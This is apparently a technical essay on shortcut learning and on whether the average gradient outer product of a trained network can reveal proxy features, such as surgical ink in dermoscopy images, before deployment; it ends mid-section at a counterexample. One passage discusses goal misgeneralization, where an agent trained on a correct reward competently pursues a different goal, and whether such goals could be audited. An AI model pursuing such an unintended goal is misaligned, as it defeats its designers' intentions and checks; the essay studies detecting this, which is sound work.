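# Low-dimensional feature learning in neural networks and the detection of shortcuts

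## Shortcuts, features and the argument to be tested

A neural network is a computer program with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples with known answers. Training, rather than a programmer, determines which properties of an example the network uses. Sometimes the network comes to rely on a property that accompanies the right answer in the training examples but has no dependable connection with it, which researchers call shortcut learning. Separate research on feature learning examines which properties a network comes to respond to and how training selects them. A recurring claim in that research is that a trained network often responds to only a few patterns in its input, out of the thousands or millions of ways the input could vary. Together, the two lines of research suggest that one could catch a shortcut early by finding those few patterns and checking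 whether any of them lacks a dependable connection with the right answer.

### Ink on the skin

Dermatologists examine moles through a dermoscope, a lighted magnifier, and some networks estimate from a dermoscope photograph how likely a mole is to be a melanoma. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested one such network, which was approved as a medical device in the European market and had been trained on more than 120,000 images. The investigators photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. The network gave false alarms for 17 of the benign moles on clean skin and 58 when there was ink beside them. Its specificity (the share of benign moles it correctly classified as benign) therefore fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the investigators cropped the pictures down to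 the lesion, there were only 3 false alarms, fewer than on clean skin, so other things around the moles may also have caused false alarms.

The suspected cause is in the training images. Doctors often mark a lesion before they take a biopsy, so ink may have been much more common around melanomas than around harmless moles. Public data contain such marks too. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) examined the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a standard skin-lesion dataset, and found ink in 621, rulers in 3,445, and darkened corners or borders in 9,187. A network could use any of these marks, but the counts don't measure how well each one predicts the diagnosis.

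### Features, proxies and shortcuts

The *intended feature* is the property of the input that the designers want the network to base its answer on. Here it is the look of the lesion itself. A *proxy feature* is a property that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the intended feature, as ink does. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that rests on a proxy feature: ink, therefore melanoma. (Many papers write "spurious feature" for the proxy and "signal" for the intended feature.)

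A proxy rarely agrees with the label on every training example. The examples where it does, here inked melanomas and clean moles, form the *majority group*, and the rest, inked moles and clean melanomas, form the *minority group*. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a simplified version of this situation. Every input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. The third number, x₃, is the proxy, and it equals the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples, where λ is less than one half. All the other numbers are noise. The rule "answer x₃" gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. If λ is 0.01, that rule scores 99% on fresh examples from the same source, so a designer who looks only at the score has little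 reason to worry.

If the data contain no minority group, the score cannot reveal a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on new pictures from the same source, so testing on those pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape.

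Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails on data that differ systematically. Under this definition, we identify a shortcut by observing it fail. Defining a shortcut by the feature it relies on could let us recognise it earlier, if we can find out what the network's answer depends on.

### What a network computes

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input. A colour photograph of 96 by 96 pixels, for example, is a list of 27,648 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. We write x for the list and f(x) for the network's output, such as a melanoma score. The network computes f(x) in layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a *weight matrix* W, in which every row holds one weight for each incoming number, so each row produces a weighted sum. The layer then applies a fixed function φ to each sum.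 A common choice of φ replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer that receives the list h therefore outputs φ(Wh). These intermediate lists are the network's *activations*. Training changes the weights in small steps that tend to lower the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples.

The *gradient* of f at x, written ∇f(x), lists how fast the output changes as each input number rises slightly while the others stay fixed. It shows which changes to the picture would change the output. It is easy to confuse with the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which training uses to adjust the weights so that the error falls.

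A *direction* specifies fixed proportions in which to change the input numbers together. For example, making the lower left corner of a picture more violet raises the red and blue values there, lowers the green values, and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. A small step v along a direction changes the output by about ∇f(x)·v, the sum of the products of matching entries in ∇f(x) and v. A *subspace* contains all combinations of a given set of directions. For example, combining north and east, including their reverses, gives every horizontal move but no vertical one.

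The *used subspace* is the smallest subspace such that changing the input, or a layer's activations, at right angles to it has no effect on the output. For example, suppose x has three coordinates and f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)². The gradient is 2(x₁ + x₂)(1, 1, 0), which is always a multiple of (1, 1, 0). Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount does not change the output, and neither does changing x₃. The used subspace is therefore the line along (1, 1, 0), which is one dimension out of three.

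Most matrices turn a direction as well as stretching it. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the *eigenvalue* is the factor by which it does so. The matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) sends (1, 1, 0) to (2, 2, 0), so (1, 1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. It sends (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to zero, so these are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0. Averaging products of the toy function's gradients gives this same matrix, apart from a constant factor. The eigenvector with the nonzero eigenvalue, (1, 1, 0), is the single direction that the function depends on.

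### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

Papers on neural networks use "low-dimensional" for at least three different things.

One meaning is dependence on only a few directions of the input. The toy function is an example, and so is a network that looks at one corner of every picture. This meaning works best for features that stay in the same place across images. Ink varies in both place and colour, and the annotators in Wegley and colleagues' project looked for it in five colours, on skin, on hair and on the lesion itself. No single change to the pixels therefore corresponds to adding ink.

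After several layers, a network may have one direction in its activations that corresponds to ink wherever the ink appears in the image. This is why it is useful to look for dependence on a few directions of a layer's activations. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, searched for such directions in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an open model that answers questions about images. For each of thousands of words, they fitted the direction in a layer's activations that best tracked how strongly a picture matched the word. They then used gradients to compute how sensitive the model's "malignant" answer was to changes along that direction. "Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) were among the top results, and the photographs that scored highest on both showed blue and purple pen marks. When the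 researchers added such marks to synthetic pictures of skin, the predicted probability of malignancy rose. On dark skin it rose with or without worked examples in the prompt, but on light skin it rose only without them.

The remaining meaning is that the weights themselves move in few directions during training. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient of the loss soon lies almost wholly inside a small subspace, where the loss curves most sharply. This subspace has as many dimensions as there are classes, and it changes little afterwards. They suggested that learning may happen mostly there, but in later experiments the loss stopped falling when researchers kept only the part of each step inside it. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, study a different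 subspace, determined by the initial weights and the first gradient. For a two-layer network with a smooth φ and a fixed second layer, they prove a bound on how far each step moves the first layer's weights outside this subspace. In their experiments, almost all of the movement was inside it.

A network's weights can move in only a few directions during training while its answer still depends on many. If the starting weights are large and random, a correction along a few directions leaves the rest of them in place, still passing on everything in the input. Movement in few directions does make the answer depend on few directions when the starting weights are close to zero, because the final weights are then almost entirely the accumulated movement. The argument about shortcuts concerns what the answer depends on, in the input or in the activations, so the path of the weights matters only where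 it helps explain that dependence.

### The argument in five premises

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) give a small example of how a shortcut can be found from a network's learned features. They trained a network to tell whether people in celebrity portraits wear lipstick, and it was right on 90.79% of test pictures. They then mapped the pixels to which the output was most sensitive on average, which required no portraits on which the shortcut fails. The map highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%.

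The general claim is much stronger. It says that if a network has come to rely on a proxy, someone can detect the proxy in the network before the network is given data on which the proxy fails. The claim covers networks that act as well as networks that classify, and the argument for it needs five premises.

1. Training makes the output depend on few directions, of the input or of a layer's activations.
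2. Averaged gradients recover those directions.
3. A simple and predictive proxy, where the training data contain one, lies among them.
4. A person or program can recognise it there without data from deployment.
5. What holds for the features of a classifier holds for the goals of an agent.

The conclusion follows only if all five are true of the same network. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true of a given network, all five would be true about a third of the time.

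Premise 1 limits how much an inspector has to search. Without it, a network could in principle use a little of each of the 27,648 numbers in a small photograph, in thousands of unrelated combinations. The used subspace would then include ink, but also nearly everything else, and the inspector would not know where to start.

Premise 2 is that the few directions that matter can be found by computing the average gradient outer product (AGOP) and taking the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The AGOP is the matrix made by multiplying each example's output gradient by its own transpose and averaging over the data. Gradients describe only the effects of small changes around the examples, so the premise assumes that these effects are enough to reveal what the network uses.

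Under premise 3, the inspector has reason to expect the proxy near the top of the ranking because of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to use the simplest predictive features and neglect more complex ones. If the proxy instead had only a slight influence, along a direction low in the ranking, an inspector would probably discard that direction as noise. The proxy could still change the answer whenever the lesion itself was ambiguous.

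The calculation returns a list of numbers. A person or program still has to recognize ink or eyes in it, and has to know that the designers intended the network to use something else. This is premise 4, and the words "without data from deployment" are essential to it. The investigators in the 2019 ink test already suspected ink, and they made their own minority group by drawing on harmless moles. Anyone who has such pictures can count the errors and doesn't need gradients. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that models should be screened for shortcuts before deployment, but the usual screening methods they describe test for concepts that someone has already named and annotated. Premise 4 is more ambitious because it is meant to cover proxies that nobody had thought of.

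The first four premises, if true, would give a method for auditing classifiers. Premise 5 concerns agents, which are systems that choose one action after another, often after training on a reward. The worry with agents is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained on a correct reward stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares such agents to classifiers that use unreliable features, since both perform well in the training setting but competently do the wrong thing outside it. Premise 5 requires the goal to be present in the network in the way that ink is, as a few directions along which some output changes, and the similarity between the two failures doesn't establish this. A melanoma classifier gives one score per picture, but an agent's goal becomes apparent only over a long run of actions,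 so someone has to choose which output to differentiate.

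## The average gradient outer product

Premise 2 depends on one matrix, the AGOP. An inspector can compute it from a set of inputs, which need no labels, and any trained model whose output has a gradient.

### Definition

Take a model f with one output and n examples, and write x⁽ᵖ⁾ for example number p. The AGOP is

A = (1/n) Σₚ ∇f(x⁽ᵖ⁾) ∇f(x⁽ᵖ⁾)ᵀ.

With d inputs, each gradient is a column of d slopes. Multiplying the column by its own transpose gives a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of slopes i and j. When these tables are averaged over the data, the diagonal entry for each input is its mean squared slope. An off-diagonal entry is large in magnitude when the two slopes tend to have the same sign or tend to have opposite signs, and near zero when their signs are unrelated.

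The table has about 764 million entries for a color photograph of 96 by 96 pixels, so researchers often look only at the diagonal, which has one value per input and can be drawn as a picture. The map that highlighted the eyes in the lipstick experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues was one of these diagonals.

Many classifiers have several outputs, such as one score for each diagnosis. Their slopes form a *Jacobian* J(x), a matrix with one row per output, and the AGOP is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x). Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) note in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that this product is the sum of the gradient outer products of the separate outputs, so an output on a larger scale counts for more. In *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018) put a weight matrix between Jᵀ and J so that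 users can choose how much each output counts. The definition also applies inside a network if the slopes are taken with respect to a layer's activations instead of the input.

### Why the top eigenvector matters

For a unit vector v, the output changes along v at the rate ∇f(x)·v. The average of the squared rate over the data is vᵀAv, where A is the average gradient outer product. Squaring keeps increases on some examples from cancelling decreases on others.

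The AGOP is symmetric, so it has d eigenvectors w₁, …, w_d at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d ≥ 0. Any direction v is a mixture c₁w₁ + … + c_d w_d in which the squares of the c's add up to 1. Substituting this gives

vᵀAv = c₁²λ₁ + … + c_d²λ_d.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed λ₁, and it equals λ₁ when v is w₁. The top eigenvector is therefore the direction in which a small change of fixed length moves the output most in mean square. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, so dividing a direction's sensitivity by the trace gives its share of the model's total sensitivity.

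If an eigenvalue is zero, the output has no slope along its eigenvector at any of the examples. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (Constantine and Diaz, 2015) states that when the average is taken over the whole range of inputs, an eigenvalue is zero if and only if the function is constant along its eigenvector. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues then span exactly the used subspace. This strongly supports premise 2, although a finite sample may miss places where the output does change.

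The eigenvectors can show structure that the diagonal does not. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) gives the example exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂). Every gradient of this function is a multiple of (0.7, 0.3), so there is only one nonzero eigenvalue and the function depends on a single direction. The diagonal alone would suggest that the two inputs matter separately, because both of its entries are positive.

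A model's AGOP need not have only a few large eigenvalues. Constantine and Diaz point out that all the eigenvalues are equal for the squared length of x when the inputs are spread evenly over a cube. In such a case premise 1 is false, and the AGOP correctly shows this.

### Where the matrix comes from

Statisticians began with the average of the gradient itself. *Investigating Smooth Multiple Regression by the Method of Average Derivatives* (Härdle and Stoker, 1987; journal version 1989) studied outcomes that depend on a weighted sum of the predictors through an unknown curve, g(β·x). The gradient, g′(β·x)β, is always a multiple of β, so its average is too. One can therefore find the weights β, up to a common factor, without knowing g.

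This method fails if the slopes average to zero, as they do for the toy function (x₁ + x₂)² whenever x₁ + x₂ averages to zero. It also gives only one direction, even if the function uses several. The outer product solves both problems. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes this history. The statistician A. M. Samarov studied the outer product matrix in 1993 as one of several averages of derivatives.

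Later statistical work used the name *expected gradient outer product* for the same average taken over the whole population and for the true relation between inputs and outcome, which the statistician has to estimate. Trivedi, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, used an estimate of this matrix to measure the distance between examples when predicting from an example's neighbours. In one test, the outcome was a sum of sine waves in 50 inputs, with frequencies that fell by 40% from each input to the next. Weighting each input separately worked well on the original data but less well after the researchers rotated the data, which mixed the inputs together. Rotation hardly affected the method that used the full matrix.

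Engineers use the matrix to simplify computer simulations, and they call the span of its leading eigenvectors the *active subspace*. In *Discovering an Active Subspace in a Single-Diode Solar Cell Model*, Constantine, Zaharatos and Campanelli (2014) computed the matrix for the maximum power of a solar cell with five uncertain parameters, using 1,000 random settings. The largest eigenvalue was nearly ten times the second, and one weighted sum of the five parameters predicted the power well. Engineers still use the matrix, for example in *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026).

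In machine learning, interest in the AGOP grew with the Neural Feature Ansatz, the conjecture that a trained layer's weights reflect a power of this matrix. One can compute the AGOP whether or not the conjecture is true. In *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) distinguish the AGOP, which depends on a particular model and its training data, from the expected gradient outer product used in statistics, which depends on the population and the function to be estimated. This difference is essential for finding shortcuts, because someone inspecting a model is looking for the departures from the true relation that a statistician would regard as error.

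### Input covariance and saliency maps

In slides for *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) describe the AGOP as "supervised PCA". Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the inputs vary most by taking the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, without using the model. If a set of skin photographs varied mainly in overall brightness, PCA would rank brightness first even for a network that ignored it completely, whereas the AGOP would give it an entry of zero. Papers also call the AGOP an "uncentered covariance matrix", which makes it easy to confuse with PCA, but this refers to the covariance of the gradients rather than the inputs.

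A saliency map shows the gradient for a single example, usually as a heat map over the picture. The outer product of one gradient has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, so it can reveal at most one direction, and it reveals none if the gradient is zero. For example, the gradient of (x₁ + x₂)² is zero whenever x₁ + x₂ = 0, so the saliency map is blank. Averaging the outer products over many examples removes this dependence on the choice of example, but it makes rarely used features harder to detect. If the output responds to a feature in only one picture in a hundred, the feature's average squared slope is a hundredth of what it would be if the output responded equally strongly in every picture.

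### A worked example

Suppose that every input consists of three signs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each +1 or −1. The correct label is y = x₂x₃, which is the intended rule, and x₁ is a proxy that equals y in most of the training examples. The four combinations of x₂ and x₃ are equally common. Training has produced the model

f = 2x₁ + x₂x₃,

which answers +1 when f is positive and −1 when it is negative.

The gradient is (2, x₃, x₂). Its outer product has diagonal entries 4, x₃² and x₂², and the last two always equal 1. The off-diagonal entries, 2x₃, 2x₂ and x₂x₃, are positive as often as they are negative, so they average to zero. The AGOP is therefore diag(4, 1, 1). Its top eigenvector is the proxy direction, whose eigenvalue is two thirds of the sum of the eigenvalues.

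The answer is right in the majority group, where x₁ = y and f = 2y + y = 3y, but wrong every time in the minority group, where x₁ = −y and f = −2y + y = −y. So far, the matrix seems to detect shortcuts very well.

Now change the coefficient of x₁ to 0.9. The AGOP becomes diag(0.81, 1, 1), and the proxy still holds 29% of the total. On minority examples f = −0.9y + y = 0.1y, which has the right sign, so this model is right on every possible input. Other coefficients show where the change happens:

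| Coefficient of x₁ | Proxy's share of the AGOP | f on majority examples | f on minority examples | Minority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28.8% | 1.9y | 0.1y | all right |
| 0.99 | 32.9% | 1.99y | 0.01y | all right |
| 1.01 | 33.8% | 2.01y | −0.01y | all wrong |
| 2 | 66.7% | 3y | −y | all wrong |

Between the two middle rows, the proxy's share rises by less than one percentage point, while accuracy on the minority group falls from 100% to zero. The AGOP averages squared slopes, so it measures how strongly the output responds to each direction. The network's answer depends on whether the response to the proxy outweighs everything else on a given example, which the AGOP does not measure.

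The threshold of one third is specific to this task. If the intended rule were the product of ten signs instead of two, each of the ten would contribute 1 to the total, and the model would begin to fail on the minority group when the proxy's share passed one eleventh, about 9%. The matrix also does not depend on how often the proxy agrees with the label. It is diag(4, 1, 1) whether x₁ matches y in 99% of the examples or in half of them, although the model's accuracy is 99% in the first case and 50% in the second.

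The 29% is still a valid warning, because the model with the coefficient 0.9 does use the proxy. Its margin is only 0.1 on minority examples, compared with 1.9 on the rest, so a little noise in the score could reverse its answer on the minority examples. The intended rule alone would have the matrix diag(0, 1, 1), and anyone who knew this could see that the first entry should be zero. The AGOP therefore gives a good reason to test x₁, but it cannot replace the test.

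Slopes can also overstate how much an input affects the output overall. Zahm and colleagues analyse sums of sine waves, of which sin(x₁) + 0.5 sin(4x₂) is a simple case. When both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, their formulas give x₂ 78% of the AGOP's total but only 22% of the output's variance. The second wave is steep but has a small amplitude, so small changes in x₂ have a large effect that bigger changes soon undo. An engineer who kept only the variable with the larger AGOP entry would discard x₁, which accounts for most of the output's variance.

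### The choice of units

Suppose someone records x₁ in units that make it ten times larger, so its values are +10 and −10. The model f = 0.2x₁ + x₂x₃ then gives the same answers as before, and its AGOP is diag(0.04, 1, 1). The proxy's diagonal entry has gone from the largest to the smallest, and from 67% of the total to 2%, although the model is still wrong on every minority example. In general, making an input c times larger divides its diagonal entry by c².

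One of the solar-cell parameters is a current between 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ amps, and another is a resistance between about 94 and 375 ohms. A slope per amp and a slope per ohm are not comparable, so Constantine and colleagues took the logarithm of the current and rescaled every parameter to run from −1 to 1. They warn that changing the bounds can change the results "sometimes dramatically". The two resistances mattered little in their results, which they attribute partly to the narrow ranges they chose.

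Activations inside a network have no natural unit, unlike the pixels of a photograph, which all share one. If φ replaces negative numbers with zero, one can multiply all the weights that produce an activation by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged but reduces that activation's diagonal entry in the AGOP to a hundredth of its value.

The usual remedy is to standardise the inputs by dividing each one by its standard deviation before computing the slopes. This has the same effect as multiplying each diagonal entry by the variance of its input. In the rescaled example, x₁ has a variance of 100, so multiplying 0.04 by 100 restores the original 4. Zahm and colleagues use the whole covariance matrix Σ of the inputs, solving Av = λΣ⁻¹v instead of the ordinary eigenvector equation. For Gaussian inputs, they prove that the best approximation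 of f using only the leading directions has a mean squared error no larger than the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. Extending this result to another distribution requires a similar inequality for that distribution.

Both versions assume that an input's spread in the data correctly measures how much it will change when it matters, which is doubtful for a proxy. Suppose that an activation is 1 when a picture contains ink and 0 otherwise. Wegley and colleagues counted ink in about 2.5% of images, which would give this activation a variance of about 0.024. In a clinic that marked half of its moles, the variance would be 0.25. For the same network with the same slopes, standardising on the training images would make the ink's entry about ten times smaller than standardising on the clinic's images.

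Weighting by the full covariance can also mislead when the proxy and the intended feature occur together. Suppose the proxy x₁ and the intended feature x₂ are signs that agree in 99% of the examples, so that their correlation is 0.98, and the model f = 2x₁ uses only the proxy. The plain AGOP is diag(4, 0), which correctly shows that the model ignores x₂. The leading solution of the weighted equation is proportional to (1, 0.98), because a change in x₁ usually comes with a change in x₂ in these data. Someone who read that direction as a list of what the model uses would conclude that it relied on the intended feature almost as much as on the proxy. Standardising each input separately avoids this mistake because it leaves the entry for x₂ at zero.

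## Whether trained weights follow the average gradients

Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that training builds a matrix close to the AGOP into the network's weights. They call this the Neural Feature Ansatz, where "ansatz" means an educated guess about the form of an answer. If they are right, each layer amplifies the directions to which the output is most sensitive, so a strong proxy shows up in the weights as well as in the gradients.

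### The conjecture

The *neural feature matrix* of a layer with weight matrix W is WᵀW. For a unit vector v, the number vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv, so the matrix records how much the layer stretches each incoming direction. The 2022 preprint states that, throughout training, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP taken at that layer's input. Later papers allow a power:

WᵀW ∝ A^α, for some α > 0.

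Raising the AGOP to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. The exponent therefore changes the directions' shares of the total but not their ranking. In the worked example with the AGOP diag(4, 1, 1), the proxy had 67% of the total. Its share would be 50% if the weight matrix followed the square root, diag(2, 1, 1), and about 40% with α = 1/5.

Some relation between the two matrices is unavoidable. If the output depends on the layer's input h only through the weighted sums Wh, the chain rule gives ∇f = Wᵀs, where s lists the slopes of the output with respect to those sums. Averaging the outer products gives

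A = WᵀQW,

where Q is the average of ssᵀ and contains the effect of all the later layers. If Q is a multiple of the identity matrix, the AGOP is exactly proportional to WᵀW. If it isn't, the later layers can boost some of the directions that W passes on and suppress others. In *Feature learning as alignment* (2024), Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala show that the ansatz amounts to an alignment between Q and the directions in which W sends its outputs.

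A simple case shows why training might produce such an alignment. Suppose W starts at zero and training takes one step on a single example with input h. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is uhᵀ, where u is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weighted sums. After the step, W is a multiple of uhᵀ, so WᵀW is a multiple of hhᵀ. The output's gradient, Wᵀs, is now a multiple of h, so the AGOP is also a multiple of hhᵀ. With many examples and many steps, both matrices mix contributions from different inputs, and they agree only as far as those mixtures do.

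### The original measurements

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. The median Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. The correlation with the layer's matrix before training was consistently lower. For the first layer of networks trained on celebrity portraits, the correlation with the AGOP was 0.970 for neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for five o'clock shadow and 0.998 for smiling. The correlation was lower in deeper layers. In a smaller network for rosy cheeks, with 64 units per layer, it was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in the others.

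Two choices in the tabular experiments favored agreement. The researchers started the first layer's weights near zero, and they subtracted the starting weights from the final ones before computing WᵀW. The correlation of 0.85 therefore describes the change in the weights during training, not the final weights. A linear relation with that correlation accounts for only 72% of the variance in the entries, so there may still be considerable disagreement.

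A network can fit its training data without satisfying the ansatz. In another experiment, the researchers froze a network's first layer at its random starting weights, so that layer could not follow the AGOP, and trained the rest to recognize glasses. The network fitted the training pictures as well as a fully trained one did, though it made many more errors on new pictures.

*Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024), the version published in *Science*, extended the claim to language models based on transformers (their standard architecture) and to convolutional and recurrent networks. Mikhail Belkin, a co-author, was more cautious about its scope in UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*, where he describes a mechanism "explaining at least some" of how networks select what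 to attend to. In *Feature Learning as Alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala also report high correlations in all layers of image networks and GPT-family models. They prove that a related alignment, between derivatives, occurs with high probability in certain high-dimensional settings. They also give a training rule that greatly increases the agreement at any chosen layer, so ordinary training must leave it well short of complete.

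### Linear networks, where the ansatz is exact

The clearest proofs are for deep linear networks, which omit the function φ and compute f(x) = W_L…W₂W₁x. Such a network can only form weighted sums of its inputs, so its Jacobian is the same at every input, but its training resembles that of a nonlinear network in some ways.

The proof needs the layers to be *balanced*, which means that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ and likewise for every later pair of neighbors. Gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, changes both sides of this equation at the same rate, so layers that start balanced stay balanced. With two layers, the AGOP is

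A = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

For two layers, the neural feature matrix W₁ᵀW₁ is therefore the square root of the AGOP, A. Each additional layer adds another factor of W₁ᵀW₁, so W₁ᵀW₁ = A^(1/L) for L layers, and no single exponent can be right for networks of every depth. The *Science* version covered two layers, and Tansley and colleagues proved the general result.

Networks rarely start balanced, but they don't need to if they are trained with *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) showed that the imbalance then fades exponentially with training time. Tansley and colleagues use this result to prove that the gap between W₁ᵀW₁ and A^(1/L) also shrinks exponentially, at a rate inversely proportional to L, so the guarantee is weaker for deeper networks.

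They tested this on a network with five linear layers, followed by a nonlinear step that the comparison left out. They measured agreement by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional with a positive factor and 0 when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. The similarity rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterward. It was already high before training because taking a fifth root brings the eigenvalues closer together, and a matrix with nearly equal eigenvalues resembles the weight matrix of an untrained layer. A similarity of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that training has aligned the two matrices.

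The linear theorem has little content for a classifier with a single score. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the AGOP of such a classifier has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and all its powers are proportional. A linear network also cannot represent a rule such as y = x₂x₃, the intended rule in the worked example. Applying the ansatz to the competition between a proxy and an intended feature therefore requires a result for nonlinear networks.

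### A condition that holds when training stops

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived such a result by starting from the point where training ends. Weight decay amounts to adding (μ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and μ sets the strength of the decay. Let hᵢ be the layer's input on example i, and let uᵢ be the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the weighted sums Whᵢ. If training has reached a point where the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero, then

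(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢhᵢᵀ + μW = 0.

Now multiply from the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀuᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to hᵢ, which we can write as gᵢ. Rearranging gives the theorem:

WᵀW = −(1/(nμ)) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ.

This equation is exact, has no exponent to choose, and applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, whatever the rest of the network does. Its right-hand side pairs the gradient of the *loss* with the layer's input, whereas the AGOP pairs the gradient of the *output* with itself and does not use the labels. For a loss of half the squared error, gᵢ is the output's gradient multiplied by the remaining error on example i, so an example the network still gets slightly wrong contributes more than one it fits perfectly.

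To compare the two, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on handwritten digits and small photographs. *FACT*, the 2026 conference version, reports that at the end of training the theorem's matrix generally correlated better with WᵀW than the square root of the AGOP did. But the correlation was poor until the network had nearly fitted the data, when it rose sharply, so the theorem is of little use for studying how features develop. The theorem also requires weight decay, because its formula divides by μ.

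The ansatz often holds approximately, and the same work suggests why. For a family of kernel predictors, which base each prediction on an input's similarity to the training examples, the AGOP and a product formed from the theorem's matrix are sums of the same terms over pairs of examples, and differ only in the factor that multiplies each term. On addition modulo 61, the two factors were nearly proportional, with an R² of 0.987. When the factors are nearly proportional, the AGOP approximates a quantity that is determined at the end of training.

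The theorem does not determine which features a network will learn. A network that relies on ink and one that relies on the lesion can both reach a point where the gradient of the loss is zero, and both then satisfy the equation, as does any layer whose weights are all zero.

### Functions for which the ansatz fails

Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample with only two inputs. Their function is f(x) = [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊, where [t]₊ is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden neurons computes this exactly if one neuron computes [x₁]₊ and the other computes [x₂]₊. Its weight matrix W is then the identity, and so is WᵀW.

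The slope with respect to each input is 1 when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations of signs are equally common, each slope is 1 half the time, and both are 1 a quarter of the time. The AGOP is therefore ¼ times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have eigenvalues ¾ and ¼. These remain unequal when raised to any positive power, while the identity's eigenvalues are equal, so no positive power of the AGOP is proportional to the identity. Rescaling the two neurons doesn't make the matrices proportional either, because WᵀW stays diagonal and every positive power of the AGOP has nonzero entries off the diagonal.

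The usual measures of agreement hardly reflect this failure. The cosine similarity between the AGOP and the identity is 0.89. The Pearson correlation between their entries is exactly 1, because the AGOP's rows, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are the identity's rows with 1 added to every entry. The correlation is perfect partly because the matrices are so small that each contains only two different values. Still, the example shows that two matrices can have perfectly correlated entries without being proportional or stretching the same directions.

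A change that leaves the function alone can restore the ansatz. Tansley and colleagues add a third neuron that computes [x₁ + x₂]₊ and give it an output weight of zero. The network's answers stay the same, but WᵀW now has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), in exact proportion to the AGOP. Whether the ansatz holds can thus depend on a neuron that has no effect on any answer. (Weight decay would eventually shrink this neuron's weights, because no improvement in the fit depends on them.)

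The counterexample by Boix-Adsera and colleagues has more serious consequences for detecting shortcuts. Its target has four inputs:

y = τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with τ = 0.02.

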